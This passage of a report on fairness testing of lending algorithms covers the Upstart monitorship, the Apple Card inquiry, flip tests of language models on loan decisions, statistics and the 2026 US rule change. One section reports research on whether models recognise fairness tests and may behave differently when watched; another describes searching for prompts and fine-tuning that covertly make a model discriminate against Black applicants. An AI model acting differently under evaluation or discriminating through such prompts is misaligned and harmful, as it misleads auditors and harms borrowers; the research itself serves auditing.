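The firm separately looked for close proxies, which are inputs that help the model mainly because they correlate with a protected attribute. It found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race. This finding would be compatible with the Center's test even if Upstart had made no changes, because a school can affect a price without being a close proxy for race. The firm could not check whether the model combined several harmless inputs into a proxy.

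It also searched for another version of the model by dropping different combinations of inputs and retraining. One version would probably have reduced the gap for Black applicants and still been accurate enough, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis ended.

Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities", according to National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*. The company adopted most of the monitor's recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold, and now tests for gaps before every update. But Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, says that Upstart and the monitor could not agree on how much accuracy a fairer model may lose. The program still considered which school an applicant had attended.

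The announcement of that report, the Student Borrower Protection Center's *Independent Monitor Ends Oversight of Upstart Network Amid Impasse* (2024), states that the monitor "did not find pricing disparities". The monitor had found some, but they were below its threshold.

### Comparing people with similar credit records

Relman Colfax compared all Black applicants with all white applicants, without adjusting for credit history. Many other studies do adjust, usually with a regression that estimates the gap that remains between people with the same income, debts and credit score. This is useful for examining loan officers, because if two customers have identical files and the officer approves only the white one, something outside the files affected the decision.

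The adjustment is much less informative for an automated program. A program that has no race input and uses no random numbers always gives the same answer to people with identical inputs, so an auditor who controls correctly for every input will always find no remaining gap between races, however large the raw gap is.

A control can also be a proxy. If a card issuer favours people who have a mortgage in their own name, and more men than women have one, comparing applicants with the same mortgage status hides the resulting gap. Controlling for postcode hides gaps caused by postcodes in the same way. Relman Colfax similarly argues that a credit score may have a sound business purpose, but another score could work as well and cause a smaller gap. Controlling for the score in use hides the gap it causes, which removes the reason to look for the alternative.

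New York's inquiry into the Apple Card relied on this kind of comparison. In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his Apple Card credit limit was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. One of Apple's co-founders described a similar experience. Within days, Goldman Sachs, the bank that made the credit decisions, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

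The New York State Department of Financial Services ran a regression on nearly 400,000 applications from New Yorkers for its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). It found that men and women with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and it found no evidence of unlawful discrimination, deliberate or otherwise. The bank could also explain its decision about everyone who had complained to the department. Spouses who shared their finances often had different credit records, for example because only one was named on the mortgage.

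This is reasonable evidence that the bank did not hold women to a stricter standard than men with similar records. It doesn't show how men's and women's limits compared overall, or whether the records put women at a disadvantage. The report describes the regression without giving a raw or adjusted gap, and doesn't explain how officials determined applicants' sex. The department cautioned that its findings did not disprove wider inequality in access to credit.

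The department did criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency. Cardholders originally had to wait six months before appealing against their credit limit, but the bank dropped this rule after the complaints. In June 2020, Apple and the bank started a programme that gives some rejected applicants steps to qualify for a card. More than 70,000 people had joined by March 2021, and nearly 5,000 of them had been approved.

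### Repayment records leave out rejected applicants

Measures based on mistakes, such as equal opportunity, are harder to apply to a real lender than approval gaps because the lender has repayment outcomes only for people who received loans. The share of known repayers who got a loan is therefore 100% for every group.

A lender that tests a new model on its old loans gets a less obvious error. Suppose 100 green and 100 purple applicants would all repay. Half of each group have strong credit files and half have modest ones. In the past, loan officers approved all the green applicants but only the purple applicants with strong files. The new model approves everyone with a strong file, 80% of green applicants with modest files, and 20% of purple applicants with modest files.

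| Repayers whom the new model approves | Green | Purple |
|---|---|---|
| Among all 200 applicants | 90 of 100 (90%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Among past borrowers only | 90 of 100 (90%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

The model puts purple applicants at a 30-point disadvantage, but in the lender's data it appears to favour them by 10 points. The purple applicants whom the model treats worst are missing from the data because the loan officers rejected them too.

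This matters for Upstart, which tests whether its model overestimates default risk for a protected group compared with others. According to Relman Colfax, when an AIR is between 0.80 and 0.90, the result of this test determines whether Upstart uses its newer technique to improve the model. If the model overestimates the risk of Black applicants so much that it rejects them, Upstart can't observe whether they would have repaid the loans.

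Besides checking whether rejected people kept up with their other debts, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. The lender would lose money on defaults, but it would get direct evidence about people missing from the repayment data.

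## Testing language models that decide on loans

Few outsiders can run a lender's own program, but anyone can send loan applications to a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This makes it easy to run thousands of flip tests, but the results so far conflict. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024) found that leading models recommended denying Black mortgage applicants more often than otherwise identical white applicants. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) found that small models' decisions differed by up to 20.6 percentage points between minority and white neighbourhoods. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found no reliable effect of applicants' names in five newer models.

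Bowen and colleagues use mortgage decisions as a convenient way to test how a language model responds to customers' names and addresses, which it often receives when answering their questions. They don't expect banks to let an off-the-shelf model approve mortgages.

### One application, two versions

The tester writes a prompt, which is the text the model receives, describing an applicant and asking for a decision. The tester then makes a second copy with a different signal of race and sends each copy as a separate request. A language model has no fixed list of inputs, so the tester has to decide how to convey race:

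| Signal | What changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Stated race | The word "Black" or "white" | Real loan files rarely state it so openly |
| Name | A name that most people associate with one group | Names also suggest social class, and the model may not react to them |
| Neighbourhood | A city, or figures about the local population | Wealth and house prices may change too |

The measured approval gap can depend heavily on how the prompt conveys the applicant's race. With GPT-4 Turbo, Bowen and colleagues measured a gap of 8.5 points when the prompt stated race and 1.3 points when it only gave a name. When it only gave a city with a high or low share of Black residents, the gap was 0.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

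Two signals of race can give opposite results. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) asked a legal model, Saul-7B, to convict or acquit defendants based on one quotation. Quotations in African American dialect raised the conviction rate by 2.9 percentage points. When the prompt instead stated the speaker's race, the rate was 14.7 percentage points lower for Black speakers than for white speakers.

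*Accept or Deny?* (Azime, Kanubala and colleagues, 2025) converted loan records from Ghana, Germany and the United States into text in several layouts, including labelled values and sentences such as "A 32-year-old female is applying for a loan". The layout changed both the models' accuracy and the gaps between men and women, so a bank should test the exact layout it uses. It should also consider whether it needs a language model, since none of the ten models beat a simple logistic regression when given the records as labelled values.

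### Answers and repeated requests

A yes-or-no answer is easy to compare but hides small effects. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) let the model answer only A for approve or B for deny. To detect smaller shifts, they recorded the score it gave each letter. Other researchers ask for an interest rate, a rating or a ranking of several applicants. For a ranking, the tester also has to vary the order in which the applicants are presented, because a model may favour whoever comes first.

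Language models often pick their words partly at random. Testers usually turn this off by setting the "temperature" to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran warn that some systems' answers still vary. The tester therefore has to send identical applications several times and compare how often the decision changes between them with how often it changes when only the applicant's name is different.

This comparison is easy to get wrong because the range of scores across groups, like the group score, tends to grow with the number of groups. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) gave models the same profiles under names from six groups defined by race and sex. In an earlier draft, they compared the range of the six groups' scores with the difference between the scores from two identical requests. The range was about 2.4 times as large, which they took as a substantial disparity.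 However, the range of six random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, which accounts for almost the whole ratio.

The final version compares the range of scores across the six groups with the range that six repeated requests would produce. It also shuffles the group labels within each profile to test whether some groups consistently score lower than others. None of its ten lending tests, five on each of two models, showed a significant difference between groups.

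### McNemar's test

Tripathy and Buckmann, who work at the Bank of England, tested Google's Gemma-3-12B on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The two versions differed only in whether the applicant had a typically white or a typically Black name. Their approval rates and flip counts imply this table:

| | Black name approved | Black name denied |
|---|---|---|
| White name approved | 397 | 12 |
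| White name denied | 10 | 1,081 |

McNemar's test uses only the 22 flips, not the 1,478 pairs with matching decisions. If the model has no overall preference, each flip is equally likely to favour either name, like a coin toss. In 22 tosses, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 10 happens 83% of the time, so the p-value is 0.83 and the result is not evidence of a preference. A split of 20 to 2 would have a p-value of about 0.0001.

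For this set of pairs, the group score is the gap in approval rates, (12 − 10) / 1,500, or 0.13 percentage points. The causal score is the share of pairs in which the decision flipped, 22 / 1,500, or 1.5%. McNemar's test concerns only the group score. If 150 decisions had flipped in each direction, the p-value would be 1 even though the name changed one decision in five. A tester should therefore always report the number of flips alongside the p-value.

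Some decisions may change for reasons unrelated to race, because any new name can change a borderline decision. Testers can measure how often this happens by swapping one typically white name for another.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. This assumption fails if a tester sends the same 12 applicants under hundreds of names, and the p-value can then be far too small. Vohra and Ravikiran handle this with a regression that allows for differences between individual profiles and names.

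### GPT-4 Turbo and stated race

Bowen and colleagues started with 1,000 real US mortgage applications. They made six versions of each, combining two stated races with credit scores of 640, 715 and 790. GPT-4 Turbo had to recommend approval or denial and choose an interest rate between 3% and 10%.

The model also recommended interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher for Black applicants. The 8.5-point approval gap grew to 13.3 points for applicants with low credit scores. The penalty for Hispanic applicants was about half as large as for Black applicants, and results for men and women did not differ significantly. Eight models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI showed similar racial patterns.

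The approval gap is easier to interpret than its conversion into credit scores. In an August 2025 version of the paper, Bowen and colleagues estimated that Black applicants needed scores about 52 points higher to have the same chance of approval as white applicants. In slides from January 2026, they gave the figure as 120 points. The larger number comes from dividing the gap by the average effect of credit scores on approval. But credit scores affected Black applicants' approvals more than white applicants', so the converted figure depends on how the calculation treats that difference.

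The researchers also checked whether race predicted late payment in 1,000 real loans, and found no significant difference between Black and white borrowers with similar finances. But the model recommended rates 0.43 points higher for Black borrowers than for white borrowers when the prompt disclosed race, compared with 0.06 points higher when it did not. This suggests that risk alone does not explain the higher rates. The evidence on late payment is imprecise, though, with a margin of error of about 8 points in a sample where 10% of borrowers fell behind.

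Adding the instruction "You should use no bias in making this decision" eliminated the approval gap and reduced the gap in interest rates from 0.35 to 0.14 points. GPT-4 Turbo is now several generations old, so these figures are a poor guide to current models.

### Neighbourhoods and small models

Agarwal and colleagues tested four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They began with real applications US lenders had denied in 2023. All the applications came from census tracts (small neighbourhoods) where at least half the residents were Black or Hispanic, or at least 30% were Asian.

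Each application had a second version with figures from a mostly white tract in the same metropolitan area, which gave 8,373 pairs. The prompt listed the applicant's finances, the tract's income relative to the area's, and its percentage of minority residents, but not the applicant's own race.

They also tried adding one of three instructions to the prompt. The table gives the denial rate for the minority-tract version minus the rate for the white-tract version, in percentage points, averaged over 15 combinations of state and minority group:

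| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-Open-Finance-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 8.8 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| Obey fair-lending law | 10.3 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 0.7 |
| Ignore the neighbourhood | 5.6 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 0.1 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 9.7 | 3.8 | 1.8 |

The 20.6-point gap was for Hispanic tracts in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of the versions with a white tract. No instruction reduced the gap in every model. Telling Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the neighbourhood halved its average gap, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened it. The researchers sent all prompts in a chat format that at least three of the models had not been trained on, which may have changed how closely the models followed the instructions.

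The two versions of each application also differ slightly in neighbourhood income. The researchers chose the white tract with the closest relative income and allowed a difference of up to 10%. If the white tracts were usually a little richer, income explains part of the gap. It is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap, but it might explain much of the 4-point gap in Qwen2.5-7B. A cleaner test would change only the minority percentage.

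The applications may also have made large gaps more likely. Real lenders had denied them all, so they were probably weaker than average, and Bowen and colleagues found larger gaps for riskier loans. The prompts also contained no credit scores, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood because they had so little information about the applicant.

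### Different reasons for the same denial

Agarwal and colleagues also asked for the reasons behind each denial, using the nine standard codes that US mortgage lenders report. They compared the reasons in pairs where the model denied both versions. In New York pairs comparing Hispanic and white tracts, Mistral-7B gave an average of 3.47 reasons for the Hispanic-tract version and 2.56 for the white-tract version, although it denied both equally often. It cited "Other" in 51.3% of the Hispanic-tract denials and 7.7% of the white-tract denials.

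This would matter to a real applicant, because "Other" gives them nothing to correct or dispute. Telling the models to obey fair-lending law made the problem worse. They cited "Other" significantly more often for minority tracts in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group without that instruction, and in 35 with it.

Some reasons the models gave had no basis in the application. Llama-Open-Finance-8B cited credit history more often for minority tracts in several states, even though the prompt contained no credit history. Llama-3.1-8B cited collateral more often, although the ratio of the loan to the property's value was identical in both versions.

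The reasons the models gave are weak evidence of how they reached their decisions, because the required format put the decision before the reasons. They also overlapped little with the reasons the real lenders gave. But a bank that copied the models' reasons into its letters would give applicants from different neighbourhoods different explanations for the same denial.

### Five newer models and forty names

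Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5-397B. For lending, they put 40 names on each of 12 invented credit files, five for each combination of sex and one of four racial or ethnic groups. They asked the models to rate applicants from 1 to 5, to approve or deny them, or to rank four at a time. They did the same for job applications and medical triage.

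An earlier study of charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one by one but penalised some groups when ranking applicants. Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurred in more regulated decisions. They planned 36 comparisons, covering three kinds of decision, three answer formats and four groups. About two of these would be significant at the 5% level by chance, so they used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are more tests. None of the 36 differences was significant after the correction.

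One lending result was fairly close to significant. Applicants with Black names were rated 0.045 points higher than those with white names, with a 95% interval of 0.016 to 0.074. That corresponds to a p-value of about 0.002, but it would have to be below 0.0014 for this to be the only significant result among 36. Even if the effect is real, it is tiny, and it favours Black applicants.

The order in which applicants were listed affected their rankings about as much as any demographic signal. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations. The difference was not statistically significant.

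The researchers also found that a flaw in their own test had produced an apparent racial gap. When they reworded the hiring prompt, applicants with Black names received an average rating of 3.01, compared with 3.43 for those with white names, because the test schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. The gap disappeared once every application appeared equally often with names from each group.

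### What this null result leaves open in lending

In lending, the ranking test was not sensitive enough to rule out a penalty like the 0.067 positions in the charity study. The smallest effect it could reliably detect was 0.132 positions, about twice as large. Adding 12,000 ranked applications made the hiring test precise enough to rule out a penalty of 0.067, but the lending test was not extended.

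The test also used only twelve credit files, and perhaps hardly any were close enough to the approval line for race to change the decision. The hiring results suggest that the hiring test had this problem. The models shortlisted 56% of applicants, and if names had often changed the decision, the gap between Black and white names would have had a margin of error of several points. The margin was about 0.4 points, so applicants' profiles must have determined nearly every decision, regardless of name. If the lending files were equally clear-cut, the test would have missed discrimination against borderline borrowers.

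Morla and colleagues' null results provide little independent support because both studies drew on the same set of invented profiles. Neither study tested applications that mention race or describe the neighbourhood.

### Names, neighbourhoods and model size

The simplest explanation for the conflict is that newer and larger models discriminate less. Qwen3.5-397B has about 50 times as many parameters as the models that Agarwal and colleagues tested. But Mistral-7B is also small, and it had almost no gap in denials.

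Results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that the choice of signal, name or neighbourhood, matters more than model size. Agarwal and colleagues found an average gap of 12 points between neighbourhoods. Tripathy and Buckmann found no gap between Black and white names in the same model, and Morla and colleagues found none in lending either. Size cannot explain the difference because the model was the same, but the applications and prompts also differed. A test that varied names and neighbourhoods on the same applications would separate these explanations.

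City names affected GPT-4 Turbo's approvals even less than applicants' names did, so a neighbourhood is not always a stronger signal than a name. But a model given only a city name has to infer the population's racial make-up, whereas Agarwal and colleagues stated the minority percentage in the prompt. Their result therefore applies mainly to systems that give a model such figures, which a bank could leave out.

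### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models the requests they had received earlier, in a new session, and asked what the requests were for. For four identical applications under names associated with different races, the models chose "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list every time. When asked to answer in their own words, they described 89% of these requests as a fairness or bias test.

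In their original answers, the models had given all four applicants the same rank. The prompt allowed ties, so this was a reasonable answer to otherwise identical applications. The models also gave equal ranks when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that they were hiding a preference.

Recognition of the fairness test is a less convincing explanation for the results on single applications. When a request included only one applicant, no model identified it as a fairness test unprompted. On the multiple-choice question, the share of responses identifying a fairness test ranged from 10% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 96% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But models also chose that answer for 74% of ranking requests that contained no demographic comparison, so they may have picked it because it was on the list.

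A tester can make a model less likely to recognize the test by sending the two versions in separate sessions and including the ordinary detail of a real loan file. Neither step guarantees that the model will behave the same way with customers. A model's later account of a request may also differ from what influenced its decision.

### Fair answers, biased associations

Tripathy and Buckmann found that Gemma-3-12B's internal calculations still distinguished between Black and white names, even though its approval rates were almost equal. They averaged the difference between its internal states for the two versions of each application. They then used activation steering, which meant adding multiples of this average difference to the model's calculations for new applications.

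At the most sensitive layers, a large push in the "Black" direction turned almost all of 32 approvals for white names into denials, but a push in the "white" direction rarely turned denials for Black names into approvals. Pushes based on the difference between two sets of names from the same race had much less effect, which suggests that the model had encoded something related to race.

The strongest steering was 40 times as large as the average difference that the names alone produced. The experiment therefore shows that the model contains information that could change its decisions, but not that this information affects decisions on ordinary applications. The results also varied by model. Steering had the most effect on decisions about applicants with Black names in Qwen2.5-14B, and it did not reliably flip decisions in Llama-3.1-8B.

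In practice, a new prompt could lead a model to act on such associations. Tripathy and Buckmann used a second model to search for prompts that lowered approvals for Black names without openly asking for discrimination. Under the most effective prompt, Gemma had to judge applicants' "social credibility", including their names and regional markers, and it approved 37.6% of applicants with white names and 10.0% of those with Black names. Under another prompt, which was about "professional pedigree" and didn't mention names, the rates were 15.6% and 7.8%. A bank should therefore repeat its flip tests whenever it changes the prompt, especially if the new wording includes a criterion as vague as "fit".

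Retraining can have a similar effect. The researchers deliberately made Gemma biased by training 5,888 of its 12 billion parameters on 500 pairs of applications. A bank that retrains a model on its old decisions might make it biased by accident, so it should test the retrained version too.

Cyberey and colleagues used steering to audit credit scoring. They set each applicant's gender to "unknown" in the prompt and shifted the model's internal representation between masculine and feminine. Changing the word for gender in the prompt altered Llama-3.1-8B's predictions of bad credit by less than 1 point on average, but steering indicated a gender effect of about 5 points, to men's disadvantage. The gap between the two results could reflect indirect cues that a single word does not capture. But the researchers derived the steering direction from sentences about gender stereotypes, so it may also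 have included some stereotyped traits.

Both methods require access to a model's internals, which a bank has only for models it runs itself.

### Decisions in several steps

An AI agent might handle a loan application in several steps, such as requesting a payslip, passing the file to another agent and then making a decision, and applicants could be treated differently at any step. AgentFairBench tests only a small part of this process. Some of its prompts include instructions to reason step by step, imagine a panel discussion or indicate whether more information is needed. But Morla and colleagues make clear that each test is a single request, and the model never receives any further information.

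In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built committees in which several copies of a model play different roles. They designed the system for hiring and then tried it on 24,000 simulated credit applications. Copies acting as a credit analyst, a risk officer and a borrower advocate assessed each applicant, and an underwriting review followed in a second stage. The researchers recorded the scores, arguments, votes and requests for further investigation, as well as the final decisions.

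Differences in approval rates between majority and minority applicants ranged from −1.8 to +3.7 points across four set-ups, so neither group consistently did better. But the committees asked for more investigation of minority applicants in all four, by 0.01 to 3.18 points. The researchers did not test whether these differences were statistically significant, and the smallest is practically zero. No agent carried out an investigation, but in a real bank each request could mean another document to find and a longer wait, even for an applicant who eventually got the loan.

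## Deciding what to do about a finding: thresholds, law and repair

A fairness test produces a score or a list of applicants whose decisions flipped, and someone must then decide whether the program needs fixing. For US lenders, the answer depends heavily on the type of loan. Since July 2026, the federal rule that covers most lending has not recognised claims based only on unequal outcomes, but such claims remain possible for home loans and under some states' laws.

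### Who sets the threshold

Themis lets its user choose the threshold, and its developers' demonstration used 20% only as an example. Upstart's monitor investigated when a protected group's approval rate fell below 90% of the comparison group's. *FairLint-DL*, which checks models inside a code editor, has a fixed limit of 80%.

The 80% threshold comes from the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted for hiring in 1978. The agencies generally treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under their guidelines, a smaller difference could still matter, and a larger one could be due to chance in a small sample. The rule is therefore a reason to investigate, not a definition of discrimination. It also comes from employment law rather than credit law.

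Lenders have complained that there is no settled standard. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the official text of the new federal rule, summarises one industry group's comment that regulators and examiners had measured disparate impact inconsistently.

The choice between a ratio and a difference can reverse the result. Here are two lenders:

| | Lender A | Lender B |
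|---|---|---|
| Green applicants approved | 10% | 90% |
| Purple applicants approved | 7% | 74% |
| Ratio of approval rates | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Gap | 3 points | 16 points |
| Purple applicants' risk of denial, compared with green | 1.03 times | 2.6 times |

Lender A fails the four-fifths rule and Lender B passes. But if each lender approved purple applicants at the green rate, 30 more of every 1,000 purple applicants would get a loan from Lender A and 160 more from Lender B. A 10-point limit on the gap in approval rates would flag only Lender B, and the 20-point limit from the Themis demonstration would flag neither. A bank that approves most applicants should therefore limit the gap as well as the ratio. It should set both limits before the test, so that nobody can pick one because the program passes it.

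### Chance and size

What to do about a finding also depends on the sample size. Suppose a bank approves 12 of 20 green applicants and 8 of 20 purple ones. The ratio of approval rates is 0.67, but if everyone had a 50% chance of approval, a gap at least this large would occur 27% of the time, so the bank needs more data before it changes anything.

A second bank approves 60% of 50,000 green applicants and 59% of 50,000 purple ones. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about once in 800 samples, so the gap is almost certainly real. The ratio of the approval rates is 0.98, which looks negligible, but 500 more purple applicants would have got a loan if the bank had approved both groups at 60%. Statistics cannot determine whether the gap is worth fixing.

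If the program always gives the same answer to the same application, flips need no significance test, but the share of applications that flip still helps decide how urgent the problem is.

### A threshold on the wrong quantity

A bank should also check what a tool's score measures before it sets a limit. *FairLint-DL* flags a person as a discriminatory case if their score exceeds 0.1 bits, a unit of uncertainty. Its published formula averages the model's estimated chance of a good outcome over all versions of the person, then calculates how uncertain that average is.

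A model can be uncertain without discriminating. If it gives every version of an applicant a 60% chance of repaying, the protected attributes have no effect, but the score is still 0.97 bits. The formula would flag anyone whose average chance lies between about 1.3% and 98.7%.

This probably explains why, on German Credit, the tool flagged all 200 people even though its "disparate impact ratio" averaged 0.94. That ratio doesn't compare groups either. It divides the lowest estimated chance among one person's versions by the highest, so an average of 0.94 suggests that age and sex usually had little effect on the output. Unless the code differs from the published formula, the result is a poor example of individual and group tests disagreeing, though the paper uses it to illustrate such disagreement.

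### How the tests relate to the law

The two scores resemble two kinds of discrimination claim in US law. The causal score measures something close to disparate treatment, which means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. The group score measures part of disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral policy harms one protected group more than another without sufficient justification.

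The causal score only loosely matches disparate treatment. A lender that deliberately uses postcodes to exclude purple applicants can have a causal score of 0 for race and still be guilty of disparate treatment. Conversely, a decision that flips with age may be lawful, because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) lets lenders consider age in a statistically sound scoring system, provided they don't count old age against an applicant. The Act also protects applicants, whereas many of the flips Themis finds involve invented people who may never apply.

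A tester should take the protected attributes from the law as well. ECOA covers race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age. It also covers income from public assistance and past use of certain consumer rights, which a tester thinking only of race and sex would miss.

The group score covers only the first stage of a disparate-impact case. The lender can then argue that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the challenger can respond that another policy would meet that need with less harm. The challenger also has to identify the policy that causes the gap, but the score covers the whole program. A court would also be interested in the lender's actual applicants rather than random ones.

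### The federal rule of 2026

Regulation B sets out how lenders must comply with ECOA. From 1977 it included an "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral policy with an unjustified discriminatory effect. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule, effective 21 July, that removed this test and stated that ECOA does not provide for it.

The CFPB bases its case mainly on the wording of ECOA, which forbids a lender to "discriminate against any applicant" on a protected basis. In 2015 the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, partly because that law forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB argues that this phrase refers to the effects of an action and that ECOA has no similar wording.

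The old effects test relied on congressional committee reports. In a 1976 report, a Senate committee said courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The CFPB considers such reports too weak a basis for liability that the Act itself does not mention. It also worries that lenders might take race into account to avoid being sued, or drop new policies because they are unsure how these would affect protected groups.

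The CFPB received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change. Critics made several arguments about the text:

- The Act tells courts to consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replies that the phrase could refer to degrees of intent.
- Congress rejected bills in 1995 and 1997 that would have limited ECOA to intentional discrimination.
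- The section of the Fair Housing Act on home loans has no effects language of its own, but the Supreme Court held that it covers disparate impact too.

The last argument seems the strongest, because that section is worded much like ECOA. The CFPB answers that the section sits next to an exemption for property appraisers, which would be pointless if the law covered only intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court relied on this exemption. But the CFPB concedes in a footnote that Congress added the exemption well after the original section, so it is weak evidence of what the section originally meant.

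Critics also object that intent is hard to prove, especially when a model makes the decision. A model that learns to favour one district has no motive, and its developers may not know it does this. Supporters correctly reply that lenders remain liable if they use a neutral policy for a discriminatory reason, but this doesn't help an applicant harmed by a proxy that nobody chose deliberately.

### Challenges in court

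The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found that it does, and two have assumed so without deciding.

Two lawsuits challenge the new rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations filed the first in Washington, D.C., on 27 May 2026. Two of the plaintiffs, the companies BLDS and SolasAI, have a commercial interest in fairness testing. BLDS provides statistical analysis to lenders and others, and SolasAI develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the judge to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments are scheduled to run until 12 January 2027. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) expects the case to reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative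 majority "may well rule" for the CFPB.

The National Urban League and an association of community development groups filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October. Rouzer (2026) sets out their case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, written for the National Consumer Law Center, which helps to represent them. The plaintiffs also object to the rule's new limits on programmes for disadvantaged borrowers and to its narrower ban on discouraging people from applying.

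### What still applies

This is roughly how the law now treats three findings about race:

| Finding | Home loan | Credit card or personal loan |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the applicant's race changes the decision | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| The lender deliberately uses a proxy for race | Disparate treatment | Disparate treatment |
| A neutral input causes a gap without good reason | Possible claim under the Fair Housing Act | No ECOA claim under the CFPB's rule, but state law may apply |

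The second row still applies because the new rule has an exception. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.6*, ECOA does not generally prohibit neutral practices, but it does cover neutral criteria that a lender intentionally uses as proxies.

The Supreme Court's interpretation of the Fair Housing Act still binds the agencies, whatever their own regulations say, but they can choose not to bring cases. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*. Enforcement therefore depends more on private plaintiffs and state officials. In September, fourteen state attorneys general announced that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to Smith (2026) in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination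 Protections*.

New Jersey has adopted its own disparate-impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders toward race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants by using the average default rate at each applicant's college, and that the company had not tested its models for disparate impact. Earnest had also automatically rejected applicants who had neither US citizenship nor a green card. A flip test on immigration status would have exposed that rule, but finding the effect of the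 college default rate requires comparing groups. The case was settled, so no court ruled on the allegations.

The European Union's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers must check training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, but the Act sets no numerical limit on the gap between groups. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest. Lenders therefore need to check the current text for the date.

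A lender with several products may find it simplest to keep testing them all. Commenters on both sides of the US debate pointed out that lenders must still comply with housing and state law. Jones, of the US Government Accountability Office, notes that the CFPB expects the rule to reduce lenders' compliance burden but doesn't have the data to estimate by how much.

### Tracing a flip to its cause

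A programmer can trace a flip in hand-written software, such as the toy loan program, to a line of code. A neural network has no such line, but a developer can look for the parts that respond most to a protected attribute.

*FairLint-DL* first finds the layer whose activity changes most when the inputs of known discriminatory cases change slightly. It then forces each neuron in that layer on or off and measures the effect on the discrimination score. For the Adult data, it selected the second layer and identified three of that layer's 32 neurons as candidates for removal.

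The paper doesn't test whether removing the three neurons the tool identifies helps. The ranking also uses the score that doesn't separate discrimination from uncertainty, so these neurons may simply affect how confident the model is. The tool can warn a developer about a dataset in seconds, but it trains its own small network on the bank's data and doesn't examine the bank's model. The three neurons therefore have no counterparts in the program that makes the bank's decisions.

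### Rules that mark unfair regions

*Fairness Invariants* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that also works on models whose internals are hidden. The tool, Remi, changes each person's protected attribute and any attributes that depend on it. It labels the original and changed versions "fair" if they receive the same decision and "unfair" if they don't, then trains a decision tree to predict these labels. The branches that lead to "unfair" become rules, such as "college rank 50 and at most one year of experience".

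In one example, a hiring program uses only college rank and years of experience. Applicants from one ethnic group attend colleges ranked five places worse than they otherwise would. Among 30,000 simulated applicants, changing ethnicity flipped 2,250 decisions, and Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of the flipped decisions.

The code allows a much shorter explanation than these rules, which Akash and colleagues call compact. Before the ethnic adjustment, nearly all the affected applicants have a college rank that exceeds their years of experience by less than five, so they form a diagonal strip on a chart of rank against experience. A decision tree splits one attribute at a time, so it has to cover the strip with many small rectangles. The rules show a developer where to look, but a person still has to work out the pattern.

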